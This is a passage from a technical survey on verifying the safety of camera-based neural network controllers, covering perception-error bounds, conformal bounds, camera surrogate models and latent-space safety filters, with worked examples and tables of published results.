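The theory also assumes that a single image determines the whole state, but a still image shows no velocities, so the camera in the simulation supplied only the position and pitch angle. All 800 images came from one viewpoint in one virtual scene. They cover the range of positions and angles well, but give no evidence about other rooms or lighting.

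### Planning where perception works

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, drop the assumption that one image shows everything. The engineer specifies which state variables an image reveals, such as position and heading. A network estimates only those, and an observer recovers the others over time. (This presupposes that the engineer can name the state variables at all, which a learned latent state would not require.)

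The method relies on contraction, a property close to Lyapunov stability: a suitable controller makes the distance between the actual path and the planned one shrink at a known rate. A contracting observer does the same for the distance between the estimate and the true state. If d_c is the first distance and d_e the second, then, leaving aside disturbances in the dynamics,

rate of change of d_c ≤ −λ_c·d_c + L·d_e,

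rate of change of d_e ≤ −λ_e·d_e + p.

Here p is the contribution of perception error and sensor noise, and L limits how much a wrong estimate can affect the controller. For Chou and colleagues' simulated car, λ_c = 2.5, λ_e = 0.6 and L = 3.28. If p were 0.03, d_e would settle at no more than 0.05 and d_c at no more than 0.066. These distances define a tube around the planned path. The planner builds a path from many short candidate motions and rejects any whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted domain, where the controller, the observer and the perception bound are all valid.

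The perception bound can take one of three forms:

- A single constant for the whole trusted domain. One bad spot makes it loose everywhere, but for the simulated drone a constant of 0.008 was enough.
- The error at a training point plus a slope limit times the distance to that point. It is tight in narrow tubes and grows with the tube's width. The robot-arm experiment used this form.
- The worst training error inside the tube plus a fixed buffer for the gaps between training points. It suits wide tubes, such as the car's.

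Chou and colleagues estimate the constants from validation data with extreme value theory, which Zanotta and colleagues used for the decrease condition. The chosen confidence level holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic even though the planner treats the bounds as exact.

The two baselines were a planner that ignored the trusted domain and one that assumed perfect state estimates. The table shows how often the machine left its predicted tube.

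| System | Training images | Full method | Trusted domain ignored | Perfect estimates assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (4 state variables) | 250,000 | 0 of 150 | 90 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| Planar drone (6 state variables) | 140,000 | 0 of 150 | 61 of 150 | 142 of 150 |

Some of these departures ended in crashes. In one, the plan took the car outside the training range, the perception error rose, the estimate diverged, and the controller followed it.

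In the third experiment, a robot arm held a rubber duck at an unknown angle and had to determine that angle to within 0.1 radians from 80×80 images. It succeeded in all 100 trials with the full method, and in seven when it stood still and watched for the same length of time. In the full method, the planner moved the arm to positions where the network was more accurate, which it could do only because the error bound varies with the state.

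In these tests, the car faced new obstacle layouts, but only ones within the range of the training layouts, and its perception network received the true obstacle positions as an input. All the images were computer-rendered. Chou and colleagues list transferring to real cameras and estimating unknown surroundings as future work. Their guarantee also covers only one planned path over a finite time.

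### Conformal bounds that vary with the state

Conformal prediction needs neither a slope limit nor a model of the network's errors. Its basic form gives a single error bound for all states, which is looser than necessary in some of them if the camera's accuracy varies, for example because motion blur gets worse with speed.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and bounds the perception error separately in each. The method requires known dynamics and a known controller, and its calibration data are independent runs with that same controller.

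1. For each run and each region, record the largest perception error that occurred while the machine was in the region.
2. If there are M regions and the total allowed failure probability is α, choose a bound for each region that a new run exceeds with probability at most α/M.
3. Compute all states that the machine could reach if the error always stayed within the local bound.

With probability at least 1 − α, a new run stays within these reachable sets at every time step. The bound holds for all steps together because it uses the largest error over a whole run.

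In the worked example, suppose the error is at most 0.05 for |x| ≤ 0.4 and at most 0.15 farther out. A single bound of 0.15 shows only that trajectories starting within 0.78 end up within 0.34 of the origin. With the two local bounds, they end up within 0.10.

Using more regions fits the errors more closely but requires more data. For α = 5%, a single region needs at least 19 runs to give a finite bound. Ten regions need at least 199, and with exactly 199 the bound for each region is the largest error seen in that region across all the runs. Waite and colleagues search for regions that give low bounds where the machine spends most of its time. One version of the search gives early steps more weight because uncertainty there spreads to all later steps. The final bounds should come from runs not used in the search, since regions tuned to one set of runs would make the errors in that set look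 too small.

On the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm and also reports less conservative results than earlier methods in two case studies.

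The guarantee covers new runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It therefore extends to varied lighting and backgrounds if the calibration runs include them in realistic proportions, and the lighting does not have to be described numerically. It does not apply at dusk if all the calibration runs took place at noon. Updating the policy also changes which states the system visits, so it requires new calibration runs.

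The guarantee also covers only a fixed number of steps, and it allows each run to leave its reachable sets with probability up to α. At α = 5%, ten independent runs could have up to a 40% chance that at least one leaves, whereas a trajectory that starts in an invariant set stays in it for all time.

### Verified keypoint detection

A non-probabilistic bound on perception error requires a proof about the perception network itself. Luo and Liu (2026) give such a proof in *From Decoupled to Coupled* for keypoint detectors, which are networks that locate landmarks in an image, such as the nose and wingtips of a parked aeroplane. Other software can then calculate the camera's position from the landmarks.

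For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the keypoint's location. The proof covers every weighted average of an original image and several altered versions of it. The method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for these averages. A mixed-integer solver then searches the set for heatmaps whose highest scores lie too far from the true keypoints. If there are none, this proves the network accurate for all the averaged images. If the solver finds some, the result is "unknown", because the set can include heatmaps that the network never produces.

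Earlier work checked each keypoint separately, while Luo and Liu limit the errors jointly. Suppose a program estimates a position as the average of two keypoints and can tolerate an error of 2 pixels in that estimate. The keypoint errors δ₁ and δ₂ must then satisfy |δ₁ + δ₂| ≤ 4. Separate checks would have to limit each error to 2 pixels, so they would reject errors of 3 and −2, even though the average is then off by only half a pixel. Luo and Liu report high success rates for the joint check, including at strict error limits where separate checks fail.

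Such a proof could supply the ε that a state certificate needs. If one pixel corresponds to 0.05 in the worked example, an error of at most 2 pixels gives |e| ≤ 0.1, and the interval |x| ≤ 0.87 is invariant. But the proof would have to cover every image the camera can take while x is in that interval.

The weighted averages of an image and a copy at half brightness include every brightness in between, so the proof covers uniform dimming down to half. It covers a change of background only if one of the altered images contains the new background.

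Movement is harder to handle, because averaging an image of a pendulum at 5° with one at 10° gives two faint pendulums, not one at 7.5°. Adding more images doesn't solve this, since their averages still don't show the states in between. A proof for a whole range of states needs a set of images that changes continuously with the state, which requires some mathematical model of the camera.

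## Can a model of the camera let the whole image-based loop be verified?

An engineer can model the camera instead of bounding the perception error. This model, called a camera surrogate, is often a neural network, and it produces images from states in place of the real camera. It provides the missing mathematical expression for the image, so a verifier can bound the whole loop at once.

### One step of the loop

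Let g be the surrogate and π the controller, which now takes an image as its input. One time step has three stages:

1. The surrogate produces an image o = g(x, z). The extra input z stands for everything besides the state that can change the image, such as the lighting, and may take any value in a fixed box.
2. The controller turns the image into an action, u = π(o).
3. The dynamics give the next state, x′ = f(x, u).

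Together, these stages form the map

x′ = f(x, π(g(x, z))).

The image is now only an intermediate result, like the output of a hidden layer. A branch-and-bound verifier only has to split the ranges of x and z, a handful of numbers, rather than those of thousands of pixels.

As an example, give the plant x′ = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u a camera with two pixels. The left pixel has brightness b(1 − x)/2 and the right one b(1 + x)/2, where b is the overall brightness and can vary between 0.8 and 1.2. The controller subtracts the right pixel from the left, which gives u = −bx. The loop becomes

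x′ = (1.5 − b)x + 0.5x³.

The worst case is b = 0.8, and even then v(x) = x² decreases whenever 0 < |x| < 0.775. Every interval |x| ≤ r with r below 0.775 is therefore a safe set, even if the brightness changes at every step.

A perception-error bound would give a weaker result here. For |x| up to 0.775, the brightness can shift the command by at most 0.155. A proof that allows any error up to that size yields almost the same interval, but it guarantees only that trajectories end up within about 0.35 of the origin. In the surrogate, a wrong brightness has no effect at x = 0, so a proof with the surrogate shows convergence to the origin.

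However, at b = 0.5 the loop is x′ = x + 0.5x³, and every trajectory that starts away from the origin diverges. The proof doesn't cover such dark images because the surrogate cannot produce them.

### The first surrogate proofs

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network uses an image from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

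The surrogate came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real. The generator's inputs were the two state variables and two noise inputs (called latent variables in most papers). The training images were 10,000 frames from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, reduced to 8×16 grey pixels. Most verifiers at the time could only handle plain ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator.

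The state space was divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all noise values. Applying the dynamics to these bounds gave a box of possible next states, and every cell the box touched counted as a possible successor. A starting cell is safe if no chain of successors leads off the runway.

The proof covered starting positions across the whole width of the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. In a second analysis, Katz and colleagues started from all positions on the runway with heading errors up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing, leaving an invariant set near the centreline.

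Each noise input to the generator ranged from −1 to 1, and values near either end often produced images with visible faults. Katz and colleagues therefore cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible noise combinations. They found that this hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. Still, the engineer's choice of range determines which images the proof covers.

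### Composition and unrolling

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) report that working cell by cell makes the reachable sets too large in two ways.

One error arises within a single step, when the verifier bounds the action separately from the state. In the two-pixel example with b = 1, let x lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The action is then between −0.6 and −0.5, and 1.5x + 0.5x³ is between 0.81 and 1.01. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between 0.21 and 0.51, but its true range is 0.31 to 0.41. The calculation combines the smallest state with the strongest correction, which never occur together. Cai and colleagues avoid this by composing the surrogate, controller and dynamics into one function before computing bounds.

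The other error comes from rounding the reachable set up to whole cells between steps. To reduce it, Cai and colleagues unroll the loop, joining two or three copies of the composite function into one larger network and rounding only at the end.

On the taxiing problem, the original method gave an invariant set of 661 cells. Composition reduced it to 383, and unrolling two steps reduced it to 240. α,β-CROWN could not handle the composite function because its first bounds on the steering angle were so wide that they included 90°, where the tangent in the dynamics is infinite. Cai and colleagues instead analyzed the ReLU network exactly, which was feasible because the surrogate and controller together had only eight layers.

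Their second problem was stopping a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state was the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and the controller received a new image 20 times per second. The surrogate and controller together had eight convolutional layers, and the surrogate had four noise inputs. They divided the state space into a grid of 100×100 cells and found collisions in simulations starting from 3,463 of them.

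Without unrolling, the method could not prove any of the other cells safe, not even those with a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 metres long. In the slowest row, the car moves at most 0.015 metres per step, but that is enough for the reachable set to touch the next cell. The method then treats that whole cell as reachable, so the set advances 0.6 metres per step until it hits the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. The remaining 3,868 stayed undecided, and unrolling more steps made the network too large for the verifier.

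A slower controller was easier to verify because the car moves farther between roundings. Only 7.4% of the cells stayed undecided at 10 images per second, and only 3.5% at five. But the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 1.7% at 10 images per second and by 4.4% at five, so a higher share of proved cells doesn't mean that a controller is safer.

### Working backwards from the collision

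In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) classified all 10,000 cells of the braking problem as safe or unsafe, using the same surrogate. They first simulated 5,000 random starts per cell and marked the cell unsafe if any led to a collision. For the other cells, they computed forward reachable sets and split a cell when the bounds were too loose.

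If that fails, the procedure also works backwards from the obstacle. It computes a set that contains every state from which the car could still collide in the time left. If the forward set at some intermediate step doesn't overlap this backward set, no collision is possible. Neither calculation has to cover the whole run, so less error builds up.

The procedure proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them with the backward calculation, and marked the other 3,464 unsafe, though a cell marked unsafe can still contain safe states. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the proofs are sound against rounding errors in the library that computes the bounds.

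### What should the extra input mean?

In the braking surrogate, each of the four noise inputs ranges over ±0.01. Nobody can say which weather or time of day this range covers, because training gave the inputs no physical meaning. The noise inputs also make verification harder, because the verifier has to bound the images for all noise values at every step.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove the noise inputs, so their surrogate produces exactly one image for each state. The surrogate's training loss gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action. A second term penalises the difference between the controller's actions on the real and generated images.

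Geng and colleagues tested four systems: a braking car in the driving simulator CARLA, a cart-pole, a mountain car and a pendulum. The controllers took greyscale images of 96×96 pixels, and each had two convolutional layers and two dense layers, with 64 units between the dense layers. All proofs covered 20 steps. With the same verifier, a GAN surrogate gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times as wide as those from the camera model.

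Even without noise inputs, the surrogate and controller together caused roughly 70% to 80% of the excess width of the reachable sets. Splitting a cell helps most along the state variable that most changes what the controller does. For each variable, the method simulates one trajectory from the centre of each half of the cell, compares the actions along the way, and splits where they differ most. (Cells that appear to contain both good and bad starts are split along the predicted boundary instead.)

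In the cart-pole problem, the pole must stay within 12° of vertical. The cart's velocity hardly affects this property directly, but it changes where the cart appears in later images, and so changes the controller's actions. A rule that always splits along the variable with the most influence on the property left 63% of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 8% for the new rule.

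Part of the gain in tightness comes from covering fewer images, since Geng and colleagues' surrogate cannot represent two photographs of the same state in different light. On the braking car, the most visually complex of the four systems, trajectories with this surrogate differed from those with recorded simulator images by 4.5% of the state range, only slightly less than the 5.3% with the GAN.

Akinwande and colleagues instead keep the extra input and give it a physical meaning. For a colour version of the braking problem, they recorded 13,056 CARLA images over 240 simulated drives, along with the distance, speed and sun's altitude for each image. They trained a surrogate on the images from 150 of those drives. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's altitude rescales and shifts its brightness and colour. The proof therefore covers a range of lighting conditions that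 an engineer can specify, with the sun's altitude anywhere from 0° to 90°. It also allows the altitude to jump at every step, which is stricter than necessary but still valid.

With this surrogate, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe and marked 3,498 unsafe in 550 hours. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. To make the proofs feasible, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network, which used transformer-style attention layers, with a smaller convolutional one. The replacement estimated distances less accurately, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the original design. But in about ten hours, the procedure could verify 120 cells with the replacement and only 10 with the original.

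### Computing the image from geometry

For simple scenes, an engineer can write the surrogate down instead of training it. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut an image into separate objects, such as the cart and the pole, and move each one according to the state. A mask α records how much of each pixel the object covers. For one object in front of a background, the pixel's value is

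α · object + (1 − α) · background.

Suppose the pole is black (0), the background is white (1), and over some range of angles the pole covers between 20% and 70% of a pixel. The pixel's value then lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The method bounds each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle instead of fixed numbers, which preserves the connection between neighbouring pixels. It then passes these bounds through the controller and the dynamics.

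Estornell and colleagues tested six-layer controllers on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps. They tended to be looser for larger images, but image size may not be the only cause because each size had its own controller. The method doesn't need a trained generator, so there is no generator training error to estimate. But the formula applies only to scenes that divide into objects with known movements, and the tests did not vary the lighting.

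The table compares the results. For Geng and colleagues, the "decided" share includes both starting states proved safe and those proved to violate the requirement.

| Study | System | Image | Horizon | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Taxiing | 8×16, grey | Unlimited | Not reported | Invariant set near the centreline |
| Cai and colleagues | Braking | 32×32, grey | Until the car stops | 374 GPU-hours | 27% safe, 39% undecided |
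| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking | 32×32, grey | Up to 238 steps | 1,043 GPU-hours | 65% safe, none undecided |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking | 32×32, colour | Up to 238 steps | 550 GPU-hours | 47% safe, 18% undecided |
| Geng and colleagues | Mountain car | 96×96, grey | 20 steps | 400 s | 99% decided |
| Geng and colleagues | Pendulum | 96×96, grey | 20 steps | 400 s | 96% decided |
| Geng and colleagues | Cart-pole | 96×96, grey | 20 steps | 800 s | 92% decided |
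| Geng and colleagues | Braking | 96×96, grey | 20 steps | 800 s | 44% decided |
| Estornell and colleagues | Two-link arm | 100×100, colour | Several steps | 26 s to bound one image | Reachable sets only |

### Replacing perception with an abstraction

Compositional verification replaces the camera and the perception network with an abstraction, a rule that specifies which estimates the network may return in each state. The closed-loop proof therefore does not have to generate images. One part of the verification shows that the real network's estimates always obey the rule, and the other shows that the controller is safe for every estimate the rule allows. The simplest such rule is a perception-error bound ε, which allows any estimate between x − ε and x + ε in state x.

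If the perception network changes, only the first part needs a new proof. But the second part must cover every combination of allowed estimates, including ones that no real sequence of images would produce.

An abstraction can also use probabilities. Suppose a network reports whether an aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the aircraft can leave the runway only after three wrong reports in a row. If each report is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance of three consecutive errors within 100 steps is at most 98 · 0.05³, or about 1.2%. But successive images look alike, so errors tend to cluster. If the first report is wrong with probability 5% and later reports are wrong exactly when the first is, the chance is 5%. An engineer could use separate error rates for clear weather, fog and other conditions, but would still have to account for errors that persist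 within each condition.

### From a finite horizon to an invariant set

A proof for 20 steps doesn't cover anything after them, and for Geng and colleagues' cart-pole, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds. The limit matters less for the braking car, because once it has stopped short of the obstacle, it stays safe as long as it doesn't move again.

One way to extend a finite proof is to show that trajectories return to where they started. If every trajectory from a set X is back in X after T steps, then X together with all states reachable in between forms an invariant set. Take again the linear system

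x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂

and the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, which a trajectory can leave in one step. After T steps, x₁ is 0.5ᵀ times x₁ + 4T·x₂ at the start. For T = 5, this is at most 21/32, and x₂ is at most 1/32, so every trajectory is back in the square. A proof over five steps therefore gives a guarantee for all time. Katz and colleagues' invariant set rests on a similar argument, since their set of reachable cells stopped changing.

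Invariance alone doesn't prove convergence. For that, a finite proof could end in a level set that already has a Lyapunov certificate for the same surrogate loop. Or a verifier could check the decrease condition directly on the composite map:

v(f(x, π(g(x, z)))) < v(x) for every x in the level set except the origin, and for every z.

This approach involves only one step, so no error builds up over time, and the two-pixel example shows that it can work. None of the surrogate studies above uses it.

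It also requires the controller to give exactly the right command for every image of the equilibrium. A perception network usually makes small errors on those images, and then the proof can only show convergence to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If the controller keeps a memory of earlier images, the state has to include that memory, which adds variables to v.

### Images that the surrogate cannot produce

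Each of these proofs applies to the real machine only if the surrogate can produce every image the real camera might take, or one close enough to it. Katz and colleagues measured this by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. This identified the better of two generators, since the distances were larger for the one that had learned only images without the dashes of the centreline. But they measured only images the generators had learned from, so the distances don't establish how well the generators would match new images.

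In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that, for every state and every real environment, the surrogate can produce an image within ε of the real one. The verifier then adds ±ε to the generated images. If this assumption holds, a proof that the surrogate loop is safe for K steps also holds for the real loop.

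Their guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers all values of the noise inputs but only a sample of starting states. If the verifier proves safety from a share p of N random starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ, the true share is at least

p − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states, which makes the subtracted term 0.03 at 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore covers only 97% of starting states even if every proof succeeds, and 87% if 1,800 succeed. The formula accounts for the uncertainty from sampling starting states, but not for the possibility that the camera assumption is false. Ma and colleagues give no value of ε for their experiments.

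They also trained the controllers to make these proofs succeed, which gave higher guaranteed shares than three earlier training methods. They tested aircraft taxiing and lane following, the latter both in CARLA and with a 1:10 scale car in a miniature city. The images were 8×16 pixels in greyscale, and the surrogate had ten noise inputs. For the scale car, Ma and colleagues adjusted the CARLA surrogate with 400 hand-labelled photographs. This was the only one of these studies to use a physical camera, but 400 photographs cannot establish that every image the car might see is within ε of a generated one.

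A physical input such as the sun's altitude makes the assumption easier to examine, since an engineer can photograph the same scene at different times of day and compare, but it doesn't remove the gap. On new simulator images, Akinwande and colleagues' colour surrogate had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which was better than the GAN's 0.19 but still far from exact. Rain, fog and other streets would add differences that changing the sun's altitude cannot reproduce. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera.

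For control, the surrogate's image error matters only through its effect on the controller's command. If, for every real image, the surrogate can produce an image that changes the command by at most η, a proof can treat the difference as a bounded disturbance. In the two-pixel example, with brightness between 0.8 and 1.2 and η = 0.05, the interval |x| ≤ 0.67 is invariant, and trajectories end up within about 0.18 of the origin. If η exceeds 0.09, no interval around the origin is invariant.

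Geng and colleagues report an average command error of 0.025 for the braking car, on a scale from 0 to 1. As with learned dynamics, an average can hide large errors in a few states, so it cannot serve as η. They suggest a statistical bound on the difference between real and surrogate trajectories, which would give a guarantee with a stated probability for conditions like those in the sample. A guarantee for every real image would still need an assumption about images outside the sample.

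## Can a certificate be stated in a learned latent space?

Perception-error bounds and camera surrogates both require an engineer to name the state variables. That is easy for a pendulum, but nobody has a short list of numbers that describes an open bag of sweets in a robot's gripper. A third approach learns the variables with a neural network. An encoder E compresses the image o, or the last few images, to a vector z = E(o), the latent state. A second network F, the world model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A classifier or value function then marks the latent states that count as safe.

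With a fixed policy, the world model maps z to the next z, so it has the same form as the closed-loop dynamics f_π. Writing the Lyapunov conditions for z instead of x is therefore easy, but working out what they imply about the machine is hard.

### Learning a safe set from past successes

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents the closest image-based counterpart to Richards and colleagues' safe-set classifier. The robot has to reach a goal without breaking a constraint, for example by touching an obstacle. An encoder compresses each 64×64-pixel colour image to a vector z of 32 numbers. A state counts as safe if the robot has already reached the goal from it, because the robot could do so again. A classifier s(z) learns to separate these states from all other recorded states.

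These labels are too low for some states on failed runs, which may start well and go wrong late. The training target for a state on a failed run is therefore γ·s(z′), where z′ is the next latent state and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and s(z′) = 0.8, the target is 0.72 instead of 0.

To choose an action, the program samples 1,000 or more action sequences, each three to five steps long, and simulates each one 20 times in the world model. It heavily penalises sequences that probably end outside the safe set or have more than a 20% chance of breaking a constraint. It then refines the best sequences, carries out the first action, and plans again. Each successful run adds states to the safe set, so the robot can gradually explore further.

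Richards and colleagues certify a fixed policy, whereas the policy in this method keeps improving. The method also has no decrease condition or verifier. The boundary of the safe set can move during a run. If no plan ends in the set, the program multiplies the classifier's threshold by 0.8 and tries again, which loosens the test for membership just when the robot has strayed from familiar states.

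The safe set still helped in three simulated tasks. The table gives averages over all training runs, with and without the requirement that plans end in the safe set.

| Task | Success with safe set | Success without | Violations with safe set | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with an arm | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

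On the pushing task, a reinforcement-learning baseline with a learned recovery policy broke constraints half as often (5.4%) but also succeeded less often (46.6%). Wilcox and colleagues explain that the baselines spent less time near the constraints because they made less progress.

They also had a surgical robot guide a cable around an obstacle, after 420 successful demonstrations. The robot soon became more efficient than the demonstrations, while two reinforcement-learning baselines failed to learn the task and broke constraints more often. They trained each method three times. The input images showed only the outline of the cable, which made them simpler than raw photographs.

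### Latent safety filters

Some states are unsafe although nothing has gone wrong yet. If a robot yanks a bag up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, look for such states in latent space. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, negative where a failure is already visible and positive elsewhere. Then they approximate a value function:

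V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(F(z, a)) }.

V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ on the best trajectory from z. Suppose ℓ is 0.6 now but falls to 0.2 and then to −0.3 even with the best actions. V is then −0.3, which marks the current state as unsafe before anything spills. The filter lets a person or policy control the robot as long as V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes a learned safety policy's action.

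Like a barrier function, V describes whether the system can avoid unsafe states, not whether it converges. V is also defined for the best possible actions, so a positive V does not mean that a given fixed policy is safe.

A latent state can also be large. It had 544 numbers in one experiment and 98,304 (256×384) in another. No verifier described so far could cover such a space, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning inside the world model.

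They checked the result against an exact solution for a simulated car with three state variables. The latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact controller can avoid it. A policy trained in the same way on the true state did so from 246.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. The latent filter cut this to 20% and left no runs unfinished. A competing filter based on the estimated risk of failure reached 22%, but only with a setting that left 70% of the runs unfinished.

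The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The system was trained on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations with spills. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four runs spilled only one sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model could not predict how they would move. They acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

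### Hazards that the images don't show

A filter cannot respond to a quantity that is missing from its latent state. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but never failed when an infrared camera was added.

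A simple classifier labelled 87% of the colour test images correctly, compared with 97% of the infrared ones. These scores gave little sign of the problem with colour images, because most images were safe and a classifier could score well without detecting many unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the uncertainty about the label an image removes, which is 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

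In their other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour image shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once. Kim and colleagues also used the extra sensors only during training, and adjusted the filter's caution to its prediction errors. Both measures made the robot safer when it had only a colour camera, but also more conservative.

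Other successors change how the filter defines or avoids failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure set by similarity in latent space while the robot is running, and a calibrated threshold sets its size. The filter does not need retraining for each new constraint, but it relies even more on the encoder, because two images can be close in latent space and still differ in a detail that matters for safety.

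### What a proof would need

Suppose somebody verified a Lyapunov or barrier condition for the latent loop. The result would apply to the machine only under three premises:

1. The latent model's error has a known bound, so that F(E(o)) is never farther than η from the encoding of the next real image.
2. The encoder never gives a safe and an unsafe physical state the same latent state.
3. The labels that define safety are right.

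Under the first premise, v must fall by more than L_v·η per step, the same margin as for learned dynamics. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that latent Lyapunov and barrier functions can be carried back to the original system under conditions of this kind. The paper applies these conditions to balancing a cart-pole and to keeping two vehicles from colliding.

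A small η is no help if the second premise fails. Take a machine with two state variables that evolve separately:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁, x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₂³.

Suppose the images show a position x₁ but not a second quantity x₂, such as a temperature. The encoder returns z = x₁, and the world model predicts z′ = 0.5z. Its predictions are exact, so η is zero, and v(z) = z² falls by 75% at every step.

The physical states (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 1.1) both have the latent state 0.4. Since x₂ follows the closed loop of the worked example, it converges from 0.5 and diverges from 1.1. Only the first state can recover, yet every function of z has the same value at both. The proof about z is correct. But as a function of the physical state, v is x₁², which is zero whenever x₁ is zero, whatever the value of x₂, so it is not a Lyapunov candidate for the machine.

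Lutkus and colleagues avoid this error by admitting a latent state to the safe set only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. In the example, every latent state can come from an unsafe physical state with x₂ = 1.1, so the safe set is empty unless a separate argument limits x₂.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) turns such a limit into a margin. Let h(x) measure true safety, positive where the state is safe, and choose one reference state for each latent state. The "fiber defect" is the largest drop in h from the reference to any other reachable state with the same latent state. In the example, take h = 1 − |x₂| and the reference x₂ = 0.5, where h = 0.5. If |x₂| never exceeds 0.7, the defect is 0.2, so h is at least 0.3 and all these states are safe. If |x₂| can reach 1.1, the defect is 0.6, which exceeds the reference value of h, so safety is no longer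 guaranteed. Calculating the defect requires the true state, which the latent approach was meant to avoid using.

The third premise can fail even in a simulator. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) trained all their networks on labels that missed some collisions and corrected the labels only for the evaluation. On a real robot, a person may have to judge from the images whether something has spilled.

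### Measuring what an encoder merges

Mootz and colleagues replace the fiber defect with a quantity that can be computed from labelled recordings alone. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. Suppose one cell holds nine safe actions and one hazard, and another holds ten safe actions. The overlap is 9/19, or 47%. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject the whole first cell to avoid accepting the recorded hazard, so it must reject at least 47% of the safe actions.

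The experiment compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball and a block is placed at random. The first encoder learned only to predict the next latent state. The second also learned to predict the safety labels. The third was a separate network trained only on the safety labels, while the planner kept using the first encoder. Each filter used an ordinary classifier instead of cells. Its threshold was set by conformal prediction to limit the probability of accepting a hazard to 2%. The last column covers runs in which the goal was reachable.

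| Encoder for the filter | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Prediction and labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate, labels only | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

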